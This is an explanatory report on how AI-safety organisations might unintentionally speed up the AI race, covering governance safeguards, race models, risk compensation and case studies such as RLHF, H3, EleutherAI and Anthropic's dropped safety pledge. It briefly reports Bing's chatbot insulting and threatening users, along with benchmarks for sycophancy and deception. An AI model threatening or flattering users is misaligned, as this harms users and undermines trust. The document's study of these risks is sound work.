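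The company's directors will also move to three-year terms, with about a third up for election each year, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report in The Standard. An outsider who gained enough votes would therefore normally need two annual elections to replace most of the board. If the trust's share passed to someone with no commitment to the mission, the directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit rules.

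The listing has also made it easier for shareholders to sue over the mission. They previously needed 2% of Anthropic's shares, which would have cost about $22 billion at the offer price. Under Delaware's rule for listed companies, they can now sue with about 24,000 shares, worth $2 million. They would still have to persuade a court that the directors had failed to balance the company's interests, which would be difficult if the directors had kept careful records of their reasons.

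### Pressure from people without votes

Anthropic's suppliers have influence over it beyond any shares they own. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), the company has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. If the directors held back a profitable model because it was unsafe, Anthropic would still owe almost all of this money. Its revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $68 billion a year, and it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. It could probably afford a delay of some months, but a delay of years would be much harder.

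Google and Amazon hold Class N shares, which carry no general vote. But they rent Anthropic much of its computing power, and in the first half of 2026 about 48% of Anthropic's revenue came through marketplaces run by partners such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic's directors would know how much it depends on these companies even if none of them ever made a threat.

Outside directors may also lack the knowledge to overrule a founder. Weiss points out that a company can neglect safety because its managers care more about profit, or because they fail to notice a danger. Independent directors help with the first problem but may be worse than founders at noticing dangers, because founders know the technology better. This is less of a worry at Apollo, whose mission director has worked on AI for years.

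Mission protections can hurt a small company more than a famous one. Investors normally use board seats and vetoes to protect themselves from founders' mistakes, and Weiss expects structures that restrict these rights to put off investors and staff. He thinks only a few elite start-ups can withstand this. Apollo's experience is more encouraging, because investors offered more money in its 2026 funding round than it accepted. But Apollo's mission directors are a minority of the board, so its investors gave up little control.

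A charity has no shareholders to resist, but its directors will hesitate to start research that its main donor dislikes, even if that donor has no board seat.

A company can protect its research more directly by making its promises specific. Its charter could require the mission directors' consent to spend less than a third of its budget on research, or to change that rule. A court could enforce a minimum research budget far more easily than a promise to benefit humanity. The founders would have to agree on this before they needed investors' money, while they could still insist on it.

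## By what routes could an alignment organisation speed up the race?

Mission directors and vetoes can keep an alignment organisation's research going, but the organisation does not control how other companies use its results or respond to its business. It may do exactly what its founders intended and still help somebody build dangerous AI sooner. This would be a capabilities spillover, in which safety work unintentionally contributes to more capable AI or to faster investment in it. It could happen in at least six ways, and all the examples below are hypothetical.

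### Through the research

Some findings about how a model works also help developers improve it. Suppose an interpretability team studying where a model stores facts discovers that a fifth of the model's computation has no effect on its answers. The team publishes this so that others can check it. A frontier developer then removes the useless computation from its next model, saving $100 million on a $500 million training run, and spends the money on making the model larger.

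Developers may not need the details of a method to learn from it. Conjecture argued in 2022 that the danger of large language models came from the knowledge that they were possible and that they improved predictably with size. If an alignment group demonstrates a new AI ability but keeps its method secret, developers still learn what is worth trying.

Other work leaves a model's abilities unchanged but removes a reason not to use it. A bank might refuse to let an AI agent make payments because it gets one in 200 wrong, which would mean 50 mistakes in the bank's 10,000 daily payments. An alignment company sells the bank a method that reduces this to two. The bank starts using the agent, hundreds of other banks do the same, and the developer spends its new income on training a stronger model. An alignment company can hardly avoid this route, because its customers are paying it to make AI reliable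 enough to use.

### Through money

A successful product can attract investors to the whole field. Suppose a start-up sells hospitals software that checks their AI agents for mistakes, and its sales reach $50 million in a year. Investors conclude that hospitals are ready to pay for agents, so they put $1 billion into 20 new companies, of which two build monitoring software and 18 build more capable agents.

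The alignment company may also buy from the developers it worries about. If it pays a developer $4 million a year to use a frontier model, and the developer keeps half of that after paying for its servers, the developer has another $2 million a year to spend on research.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings forward the expected arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). The number of competing firms determines whether it also makes a catastrophe more likely once AGI arrives.

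### Through people and rivals

Alignment organisations also train people whom frontier developers want to hire. A graduate might join one to study deception and spend two years learning to run experiments on hundreds of processors. A developer then offers her three times the salary, and she joins the team that trains its next model, bringing skills that would have taken her many months to learn there. If she joined the developer's safety team instead, her move could reduce risk.

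Finally, a new company can make others hurry simply by looking like a competitor. Suppose an alignment start-up trains a model almost as good as the best, intending only to study it. A frontier developer decides its lead has shrunk and releases its own model two months early, with less testing than planned.

An alignment start-up with good intentions can still speed up the race if its rivals cannot see those intentions. When Conjecture launched, its website described it as an artificial general intelligence company, and a reader asked how it would prove to other developers that it was not competing with them. Conjecture replied that the wording was overzealous and that it had no concrete proposal for signalling this reliably.

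*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) supports the idea that competitive position affects caution. Players in a two-player race chose between safe and unsafe development, and falling behind pushed them towards the unsafe choice. A company's directors may behave differently from people in a game, and they can also let a rival go first and learn from its experience. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that competition can lead firms to deploy AI too early, but can also lead them to hold back to learn from a rival.

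### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of the worry about hurrying. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ* with every value equally likely. Each then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety), and the team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the AI. The AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

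Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the others. A team with *e* = 0 does not care who wins, while one with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own level of safety.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, and both know this. If the stronger team chooses safety *s*, the weaker one can overtake it by choosing a level just below *s* − 0.3. Its AI would then work with a probability of about *s* − 0.3. If it lets the stronger team win instead, its expected value is (1 − *e*)*s*. The stronger team therefore keeps its lead only if

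*s* − 0.3 ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*

which means that *s* can be at most 0.3/*e*. With *e* = 1 the stronger team chooses 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. With *e* = 0.5 it can afford 0.6, and the chance falls to 40%.

If a third team enters with a capability of 0.7, the leader's advantage shrinks from 0.3 to 0.1. With *e* = 1, the leader can then maintain a safety level of only 0.1, and the chance of disaster rises to 90%. If the newcomer's capability were 0.4, nothing would change, because the team at 0.5 would still be the leader's closest rival. When teams know one another's capabilities, a newcomer makes the leader hurry only if its capability is closer to the leader's than any other rival's is.

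The next table shows the chance of disaster averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have, calculated with Armstrong and colleagues' formulas. For instance, if nobody knows any team's capability, every team chooses *s* = *µ*/(*en*), or complete safety if that is more than 1.

| Teams, enmity and range of capability | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
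|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5, *µ* = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Less enmity between teams always reduces the risk. A higher *µ* also reduces it, because teams gain less from cutting safety when capability differences are large. Adding teams usually increases the risk, except when each team knows only its own capability and *µ* is high. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

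The surprising result is that the race is safest when teams don't know where they stand. A leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions, but a team that doesn't know its position has no particular reason to. Testers such as METR could therefore make the race more dangerous by publishing findings that let every developer see how capable its rivals' models are.

But the teams in this model choose once and cannot react to each other, so they cannot use information to cooperate. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh let two firms change speed at any time. Hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain in their model, because a firm whose new abilities stay hidden until it deploys them can secretly break an understanding to go slowly and build a larger lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh also found, in *Racing to Ruin* (2026), that openness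 is not enough, because firms with too little confidence in each other's rationality race until disaster strikes. Since real developers watch and respond to each other for years, these later models seem a better guide to whether testers should publish.

### Where a seller of safety fits

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge several simplifications, such as that teams could feel different amounts of enmity towards different rivals or have only a vague idea of each other's capabilities. For an alignment organisation, a more important simplification is that everyone in the model is trying to build the first AI. A company that sells tests or monitoring has no score in the model and cannot win, so its effect on the race depends on how its product affects the competing teams.

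If the organisation's product makes the second team more capable, the leader has to cut safety to stay ahead. The risk is much lower if the product instead reduces how much capability a team gives up for safety. Suppose a new method halves the capability lost for each unit of safety, so that a team's score becomes *c* − ½*s*. At full enmity, a leader with an advantage of 0.3 can then choose a safety level of 0.6 instead of 0.3, and the chance of disaster falls from 70% to 40%. Across all possible capabilities, this has the same effect as doubling *µ*, so the risk falls from the value in the first row of the table to the value in the last.

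The hopeful reply to fears about alignment companies is that their work could lower the extra cost of deploying an aligned system, which *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) calls the safety tax. When the tax is low, a developer that wants to be careful loses less ground to its rivals.

### When developers spend the safety gain on speed

The hopeful reply assumes that a team's capability is fixed, so a team that spends less on safety cannot use the savings to build something more powerful. In *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022), developers choose performance as well as safety.

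Suppose a developer could build a model with a performance of 100 at a 10% risk of disaster. A new safety method cuts the risk at that performance to 5%, but it also lets the developer build a model with a performance of 120 at the original 10% risk. If competitors are likely to choose 120, the developer may feel it has to as well, in which case customers get a better model but the risk of disaster stays at 10%.

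Economists call this risk compensation, which means taking more risk when an activity becomes safer. According to Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, competition can completely cancel out a small improvement in safety, but not a large one. Even a small improvement helps if developers already build the most powerful models they can, because they cannot respond by building stronger ones. Safety research may therefore do more good among reckless developers than among moderately careful ones. In the SPT model, safety improvements can even increase overall risk, but Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice because it requires quite restrictive assumptions.

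Developers can also respond by doing less safety work themselves. The forum post *Notes on risk compensation* calls this crowding out and treats it separately. If an alignment organisation gives a developer a free test for deception, the developer might move its own deception researchers to another project.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much of the benefit of better safety research might be lost because companies speed up in response. In its scenario, three equal companies each put half their computing power into making AI more capable. They take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. If safety research became 25% more productive and the companies kept the same speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 63%. But they would respond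 by putting 61% of their computing power into capabilities, so the chance would fall only to 66%. With larger improvements in productivity, this response would cancel up to about a third of the reduction in risk.

The scenario's inputs are illustrative assumptions, so these percentages are not forecasts. Still, at least two thirds of the benefit remains in each of the improvements Gan tries, which differs from the claim that competition cancels safety research altogether.

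What safety research achieves matters too. In the simplest version of Fudenberg and Koh's first model, disaster strikes at a constant rate *λ* whenever the best AI is too capable for existing safety methods. Safety advances at speed *g*, measured as a fraction of the fastest possible capability progress. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate *β*. The firms cannot sustain a safe pace if

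*λ* < (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*)

and racing at full speed stops being an equilibrium if

*λ* > (1 − *g*)*α*

If *α* = 2, *β* = 1, *λ* = 0.3 and *g* = 0.5, the two thresholds are 0.5 and 1, so the firms race. If safety research speeds up to *g* = 0.9, the thresholds fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and the firms can keep to a safe pace. A method that instead makes disasters rarer, without helping safety catch up, increases the incentive to race. If it lowered *λ* to 0.05, the firms would race again, although each month of racing would be less dangerous than before.

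*Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom*, another forum post, argues that safety research could help reckless developers if only careful ones adopt it (p doom is the probability of an AI catastrophe). If no law requires the extra safeguards that researchers show are needed, careful developers add them anyway and slow down. Reckless developers don't, so they attract more investment, use their stronger models to speed up their own research, and take the lead. The post describes the claim that careful developers are slower as its weakest premise. The argument also applies mainly to research that adds new checks. A method that lets developers run an existing check with fewer resources helps careful developers most, since they are the ones running it.

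### What one small company changes

The most common defence of an alignment start-up is that its effect on the race is tiny. This is clearly right for purchases, since $4 million is about half an hour of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate.

But a small company probably contributes little to alignment as well, so the small size of the harm doesn't show that the benefit outweighs it. A better defence is that far fewer people work on alignment than on capabilities, so each one makes more difference. Suppose 1,000 people would take 60 months to solve the alignment problem, and 50,000 would take 60 months to build dangerous AI. If the work divides perfectly, another 15 alignment researchers would save about 27 days. Even if their work helped capabilities as much as that of 15 capabilities researchers, it would bring dangerous AI forward by only about half a day.

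This calculation treats everyone as average, but one widely copied technique, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, can matter more than thousands of ordinary working days. The calculation may also be too optimistic about alignment, because extra people save little time on research that has to happen in sequence.

The defence is also weaker for a company that plans to become large. If a fourth equal competitor joined the race in Gan's scenario, the 18 months would shrink to less than 15 and the chance of catastrophe would rise from 75% to 81%. Founders cannot reasonably assure alignment researchers that their company will have no effect while telling investors that it will be among the leading AI companies.

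Conjecture's plan to build products on existing AI capabilities suggests a different defence. A company that does this doesn't need to train a stronger model, so it can avoid speeding up the race through its own research or by threatening the leaders. But it still shows investors how much money AI can make, especially if its product sells well. Conjecture thought many more companies could follow the same strategy and make large profits. If they did, the developers whose models they rented would also gain many more customers.

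### Time saved and time lost

A simple test puts the benefit and the harm in the same unit. Let *C* be the number of months until somebody builds dangerously capable AI, and *A* the number until researchers have adequate methods for aligning it. The safety margin is *C* − *A*. A project that saves *a* months on alignment and brings dangerous capabilities forward by *d* months changes the margin to

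(*C* − *d*) − (*A* − *a*) = (*C* − *A*) + (*a* − *d*)

The project therefore helps if *a* is greater than *d*. For example, if dangerous AI is 60 months away and alignment methods are 66 months away, the methods will be six months late. A project that brings alignment methods two months closer and dangerous AI half a month closer would leave the methods four and a half months late, and other projects would have to make up the difference.

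Both numbers are very hard to estimate. Estimating *a* requires knowing how much sooner one project will give the field good methods, when somebody else might have made the same discovery a year later. The discovery may also turn out to be wrong, or developers may ignore it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) notes that nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces the danger.

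Estimating *d* requires information that developers keep secret, such as which published ideas they use and what they would have done without those ideas. Small gains can also compound, because a slightly better model helps its developer build the next one sooner. And nobody can tell how much of an investor's enthusiasm came from one start-up's sales.

The two numbers also affect each other. Stronger models can help with alignment research, so bringing capabilities forward may bring some alignment results forward too. But *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that faster development leaves researchers less time to study AI at each level of capability. A founder who counts only the better research tools will underestimate the harm.

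The effect of an extra month also varies. In Gan's scenario, one extra month before AI surpasses human scientists would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 73%. If the chance at full speed were 25%, the month would lower it to just under 24%. If safety researchers learned nothing in the extra time, slowing down would make a catastrophe more likely, because people would live with dangerous models for longer.

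The estimate is especially sensitive to rare, large spillovers. Suppose a project saves ten days on alignment and will probably bring capabilities forward by only one day, but has a 5% chance of producing a technique that brings them forward by six months. The expected loss is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 180, or about ten days, which cancels the gain. If the chance is 2%, the project is clearly worthwhile, but if it is 10%, the project does more harm than good. Its founders would have to guess the chance before doing the research.

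## What does the record show about safety work speeding up AI?

A founder can look at earlier cases to guess how likely a project is to speed up AI. It is fairly easy to find out what happened in the best-known cases, but much harder to tell how soon somebody else would have done the same thing.

### Learning from human feedback

People argue most about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Paul Christiano, who later founded the Alignment Research Center, wrote about the idea in 2015 and began working on it full-time at OpenAI in 2017. He thought the simplest way to align AI was to train it to take actions that people rated highly. He expected this to fail with very capable systems and wanted to study better versions, in which AI assistants help people judge. But most researchers he talked to thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so he first had to show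 that it worked.

His team published its first results in 2017. Geoffrey Irving, who now leads Resolution, then started a group at OpenAI that applied the method to language models and finished its first project in 2019. OpenAI later used RLHF to train ChatGPT.

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Christiano defended the work, arguing that OpenAI could instead have trained ChatGPT on examples of good conversations and had a very similar effect. In his view, people were impressed mainly because they could talk to the model directly and had not noticed how good language models had become. He also thought that other people would have developed RLHF, and that holding it back would only have made later progress more abrupt. He guessed that all his work at OpenAI, including early training of language models, had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

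Oliver Habryka, who helps run the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He considered RLHF almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, the language model OpenAI had released in 2020. No other laboratory focused on capabilities had built its own RLHF system in the meantime except Anthropic, many of whose staff came from OpenAI. Christiano replied that the underlying model had also improved greatly, and that John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have done something equally good without him. Habryka did not accept Schulman as an independent example, because Schulman also cared about safety.

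The two disagreed less when they put numbers on the effect. Habryka estimated that ChatGPT had added $10 billion to total AI investment of $200–500 billion a year, an increase of 2–5%, which Christiano found plausible. Christiano thought that powerful AI would have arrived 1 to 4 weeks later if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because he expected the extra money to go more directly into building powerful AI than most AI investment does, and because ChatGPT had set off a race between Microsoft and Google.

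Both estimates are for ChatGPT as a whole. Habryka attributed at least half of its effect to RLHF, which would make RLHF responsible for at least four to eight weeks of the speed-up. If Christiano was right that training on good conversations would have worked nearly as well, RLHF made almost no difference.

Microsoft's release of a chatbot in its Bing search engine in February 2023 provided some evidence on this question. The chatbot insulted and threatened some users. Habryka thought that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and that the result was not a viable product. But he was relying on an outsider's guess about the training. The chatbot could also search the web, so users could publish pages designed to provoke it. The comparison is therefore suggestive, but far from a controlled test.

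People also disagree about how much RLHF helped alignment. Christiano admitted that the more advanced methods he had hoped to build on it needed models about a hundred times larger than he had expected. Safety researchers could therefore have worked on something else and waited for others to develop RLHF. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) defends RLHF as real safety research and credits it with enabling the company's later work on debate between AI systems and on Constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow written principles.

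There is good evidence that safety researchers developed a method that OpenAI used in its most important product. The evidence about how much this sped up AI is little more than two informed people's guesses. Somebody would almost certainly have trained chatbots this way eventually, so it is more believable that the work sped up AI by weeks than by years.

### When safety scores measure capability

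The RLHF dispute is hard to settle partly because people usually prefer the answers of a more capable model. Many safety tests have a similar problem. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared 26 chat models and, separately, 27 base models, which have had no chat training.

They started with 12 ordinary benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the scores in a table *B*, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescaled each column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A standard technique, principal component analysis, then found the list of weights, *PC₁*, that best separates the models:

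capability score of model *i* = (*B* · *PC₁*)*ᵢ*

This single score accounted for about 71% of the variation among the chat models. Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and calculated Spearman's correlation between the two rankings. When there are no ties, this is

*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*k*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *n* is the number of models and *k* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose four models rank 1, 2, 3 and 4 on capability and 1, 3, 2 and 4 on safety. The squared differences add up to 2, so *ρ* = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8, or 80%.

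The next table gives some of the results for chat models. A higher score always means a safer model, so a negative correlation means that more capable models tended to score lower.

| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages (used in research on overseeing AI) | 89% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82% |
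| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats social groups equally in decisions | 33% |
| GCG | Resists automatically generated attacks | −28% |
| Sycophancy | Does not simply agree with the user | −67% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

For comparison, the ordinary capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. About half the safety tests correlated closely with capability. A developer can raise its scores on those tests by training a larger model and then advertise the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. Researchers may do the same to win grants.

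The correlations do not prove that safety research makes models more capable, because they compare different models, while a safety researcher usually tries to improve one. Ren and colleagues give the example of the Brier score, a common measure of how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Its correlation with accuracy across language models was 95.5%, but it can still be useful for comparing two methods on the same model. A team that claims to have made a model more truthful should therefore check whether it has also become better at unrelated tasks.

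These results are dated because the models included Llama 3 and Mixtral, which 2026 models far surpass, and developers have since worked hard on sycophancy and resistance to attacks. Anthropic's automated researchers reduced sycophancy and nine other faults without enlarging the models, so at least some safety scores can improve independently of model size.

### How interpretability informed H3 and Hyena

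Interpretability research has influenced the design of new models, as their designers have acknowledged. In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described induction heads, parts of a language model that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. They argued that this ability explains most of how transformers, the usual design for language models, learn from the text in a prompt.

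*Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) used this idea to improve the state space model, a rival to the transformer that had been worse at language. A transformer's attention mechanism compares every token with every other, so its computation grows with *N*² for a text of *N* tokens. A state space model instead carries forward a running summary of the text, and its computation grows with *N* log *N*. For 8,000 tokens, that is 64 million steps for attention and about 104,000 for a state space model, ignoring constant factors.

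To find out why, Fu and colleagues tested small models on two artificial tasks. In the induction-head task, the model had to recall which token had followed a special marker. In associative recall, it was given pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", followed by "a", and had to output "2". Existing state space models often failed. The researchers therefore designed H3 with one part that stored recent tokens, another that stored a token for much longer, and multiplications that let it compare tokens.

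| Design | Induction-head task | Associative recall | Perplexity on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4D (state space) | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 |
| Gated state spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 20.6 |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. In larger models of about 125 million parameters, H3 nearly matched the transformer, and a version of H3 with two attention layers beat it with a perplexity of 19.6.

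Researchers call this approach mechanistic design. Hyena followed in early 2023, and its designers wrote that they could not have done the work without research into how transformers function. *Hyena Hierarchy* (2023) also reports that designs that did better at associative recall tended to predict real text better, so researchers might be able to judge a design with little compute by testing tiny models. *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures* (2024) extended the method to a wider set of tasks.

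The commercial effect seems to have been modest. Fu and colleagues trained H3 only up to 2.7 billion parameters, when GPT-3 already had about 175 billion, and no leading developer has said that it used H3 or Hyena in a frontier language model. But Tri Dao, one of H3's designers, later co-designed Mamba, which builds on H3. Several companies have combined Mamba with attention in their models. Evo 2, the Arc Institute's DNA model, uses a design descended from Hyena.

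The H3 team might also have found the weakness without Anthropic. According to *Zoology* (2023), work on associative recall goes back to 1969, and researchers had tested several earlier kinds of neural network on it. Much of H3's speed came from using computer hardware better, which had nothing to do with interpretability. Anthropic's research probably saved the designers some time, but there is no sign that it advanced the frontier more than slightly.

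Some alignment researchers still consider H3 a warning. They expect general discoveries about neural networks to help capabilities first, because far more people work on capabilities than on alignment, and they would prefer interpretability researchers to concentrate on models' values. Others reply that hardly any changes to neural network design remain useful in much larger models. A commenter on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* doubts that interpretability is especially likely to raise capabilities. Both sides could be right if large spillovers are rare, but we can't tell how often they happen from one modest case.

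### EleutherAI's open models

Fu and colleagues trained the larger versions of H3 on the Pile, a free collection of text from EleutherAI. Many of Conjecture's first staff came from EleutherAI, a volunteer group. It released the Pile at the end of 2020 and then a series of open language models, including GPT-J in 2021 and GPT-NeoX-20B in 2022. Its members argued that safety researchers outside the large companies needed such models to study. They thought releasing them added little danger because OpenAI had already shown that large language models worked.

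Safety researchers did use EleutherAI's open models. In 2022 one team used GPT-J to study where a model stores facts and how to edit them. In 2023 EleutherAI released Pythia, a family of models in eight sizes, with copies saved throughout training so researchers could watch abilities develop. Some early research on sparse autoencoders used Pythia models. Researchers could not have done this work through a company's API.

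Companies used EleutherAI's work too. Meta included part of the Pile in the training data for its first Llama models. Stability AI, the London company known for the image generator Stable Diffusion, gave EleutherAI computing power, employed some of its contributors and helped to fund the non-profit institute that the group became in 2023. That year Stability released its own language models, trained on a new collection of text based on the Pile.

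Stability would probably have attracted investors anyway, because its success came from image generation, and university researchers in Munich had done much of the work behind Stable Diffusion. Others would also have released large language models, as Meta and BigScience, an international research project, did in 2022. EleutherAI may have made capable open models available a year or so earlier. Its models gave start-ups and academics something to build on but would have taught the leading developers little, since they already had stronger ones.

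The users of EleutherAI's data and models are well documented, but nobody knows how much faster AI developed as a result. The benefit to safety research is easier to see, though researchers could have done some of the same work a year or two later on Meta's models.

### Epoch AI, FrontierMath and Mechanize

Epoch AI measures trends in AI and does not do alignment research, but much of its money came from donors who worry about AI risk. In 2024 it published FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems written by mathematicians. That December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, while earlier models had solved about 2%. Epoch revealed only then that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions.

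Many of the mathematicians had not known this, and some said they might have refused to take part. Epoch admitted that it should have been more open, and explained that its contract had prevented it from disclosing the funding sooner. It said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and Epoch kept back a separate set for its own tests. Critics pointed out that a developer can still benefit from a good test by using the scores to choose between training methods.

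This probably had little effect on the speed of AI. A few hundred problems are a tiny amount of data, and OpenAI could have hired mathematicians itself to write them. The secrecy mattered more, because it damaged trust in Epoch and made it harder for outsiders to judge the o3 result.

In April 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, started Mechanize with two Epoch colleagues, Matthew Barnett and Ege Erdil. The company builds simulated workplaces, tests and training data for AI agents. Fortune reported that Mechanize wanted to "enable the full automation of the economy", and that it described its potential market as the roughly $60 trillion that workers worldwide earn each year. Hobbhahn of Apollo Research expects developers to ask safety companies for training environments like these.

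Critics feared a repeat of Anthropic, in which people with links to effective altruism start a company that makes AI more capable. Some thought that people who had benefited from safety donors' money and reputation owed those donors some restraint. Others thought the critics had misunderstood Epoch. One of the founders had already publicly favoured faster AI development, so that people could enjoy its benefits sooner. An organisation that forecasts AI also needs staff who disagree about risks and dates. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's director, wrote that he too had become more sceptical of AI risk as he learned more.

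The knowledge and reputation that Mechanize's founders gained at Epoch must have helped them start the company. But they could probably have gained both elsewhere, and other companies sell similar training environments. So although the founders clearly moved from a donor-funded organisation to capabilities work, there is no good evidence yet of how much faster AI will develop as a result.

### Anthropic's case for working at the frontier

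Anthropic is by far the largest case. Before it existed, several of its founders helped make AI more capable at OpenAI, where in 2019 they worked out how predictably language models improve with size and then led the effort to train GPT-3. Christiano considers this kind of work a better reason for criticising safety-minded researchers than RLHF is. But people with other motives also worked on GPT-3, and OpenAI's leaders wanted to build it, so OpenAI would probably have built it somewhat later without Anthropic's future founders.

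The founders left and started Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic argued in 2023 that safety researchers need frontier models for several reasons:

- The most serious dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability.
- Methods such as Constitutional AI work only on large models.
- Researchers need to see how safety methods change as models grow.
- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, people will need convincing evidence of it.

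Anthropic acknowledged that its research might speed up dangerous technology, and said it generally did not publish its work on capabilities. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but used it only for safety research. It released Claude in March 2023, several months after ChatGPT. The delay showed real restraint, because an earlier release might have made Anthropic the company that introduced the public to chatbots.

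In *The Checklist*, Anthropic's Sam Bowman writes that the company's safety researchers will lose access to the most advanced models if it falls behind, either because it cannot get enough computing power or because it misses an important new method. This is true, but it applies to every new generation of models, so it gives Anthropic a reason to keep building stronger ones for as long as its rivals do.

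Critics also object that Anthropic expects larger models to behave unpredictably. That is a good reason to study them if alignment is fairly easy, but a reason not to train them if it is close to impossible. Anthropic replies that nobody knows which is the case, and that it would warn the world if safety methods were failing, though it admits that the signs could be sudden and hard to spot.

Anthropic's own research gives the frontier argument mixed support. Its first well-known sparse autoencoder results, in 2023, came from a one-layer model that a university could have trained. By contrast, its automated researchers needed a recent Claude model, and METR could not have examined AI's effect on Anthropic's research without access to the company. The argument seems strongest for research on what the newest models do, and weaker for research on how neural networks work in general.

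### Anthropic's growth and its broken pledge

Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to about $68 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The company can spend this money on safety research and stronger models. Some of its customers would otherwise have paid OpenAI or Google, so not all of the revenue is extra money for AI development. But Anthropic has become another strong competitor, which is a danger in most of the race models in the previous section.

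In 2023 Anthropic promised never to train a system unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. It dropped this promise in February 2026. Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, a summary of a TIME article, reports that the board approved the change unanimously. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that promises by one company made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Under the new policy, Anthropic would match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts, but it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead.

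Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, 2026). This could well be true, and one company's pause would achieve less than an agreement among all developers. But its original promise to stop mattered most when competitors were close, which is when the new policy lets Anthropic continue. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced the promise with published safety goals and regular risk reports, some with outside review. These give the public more information about the dangers but don't require the company to stop.

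Tech Brew (2026) observed that Anthropic arguably studies AI's faults more than anyone yet develops new models just as aggressively. According to Fortune (2026), a researcher who resigned in September 2026 wrote that the company's staff understand the risks but are "locked in a race to get there first". He said they believed that no rival would behave as responsibly. His account is useful evidence of the mood inside the company, though it comes from one person. The resignation of Mrinank Sharma, who led a safety research team, is weaker evidence because his letter warned of a world in peril but mentioned Anthropic only vaguely and did not explain why he was leaving (CNN, 2026).

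Later in September, Amodei called on the industry to slow down. He proposed embedded evaluators, which Anthropic and then OpenAI promised, as well as coordination between developers on the pace of progress and cooperation between governments. Anthropic could not carry out the last two alone. Supporters can fairly say that people will listen to the head of a leading AI company when they would not listen to an outside researcher. Critics can reply that Amodei called for restraint while his company was preparing to sell shares to the public.

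Anthropic has also described one of the main causes of faster progress as a danger. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* warns that AI systems are automating AI research, which could make other risks worse. In his essay of the same name, Amodei says that AI now writes most of the code at major AI companies, and Anthropic is one of them.

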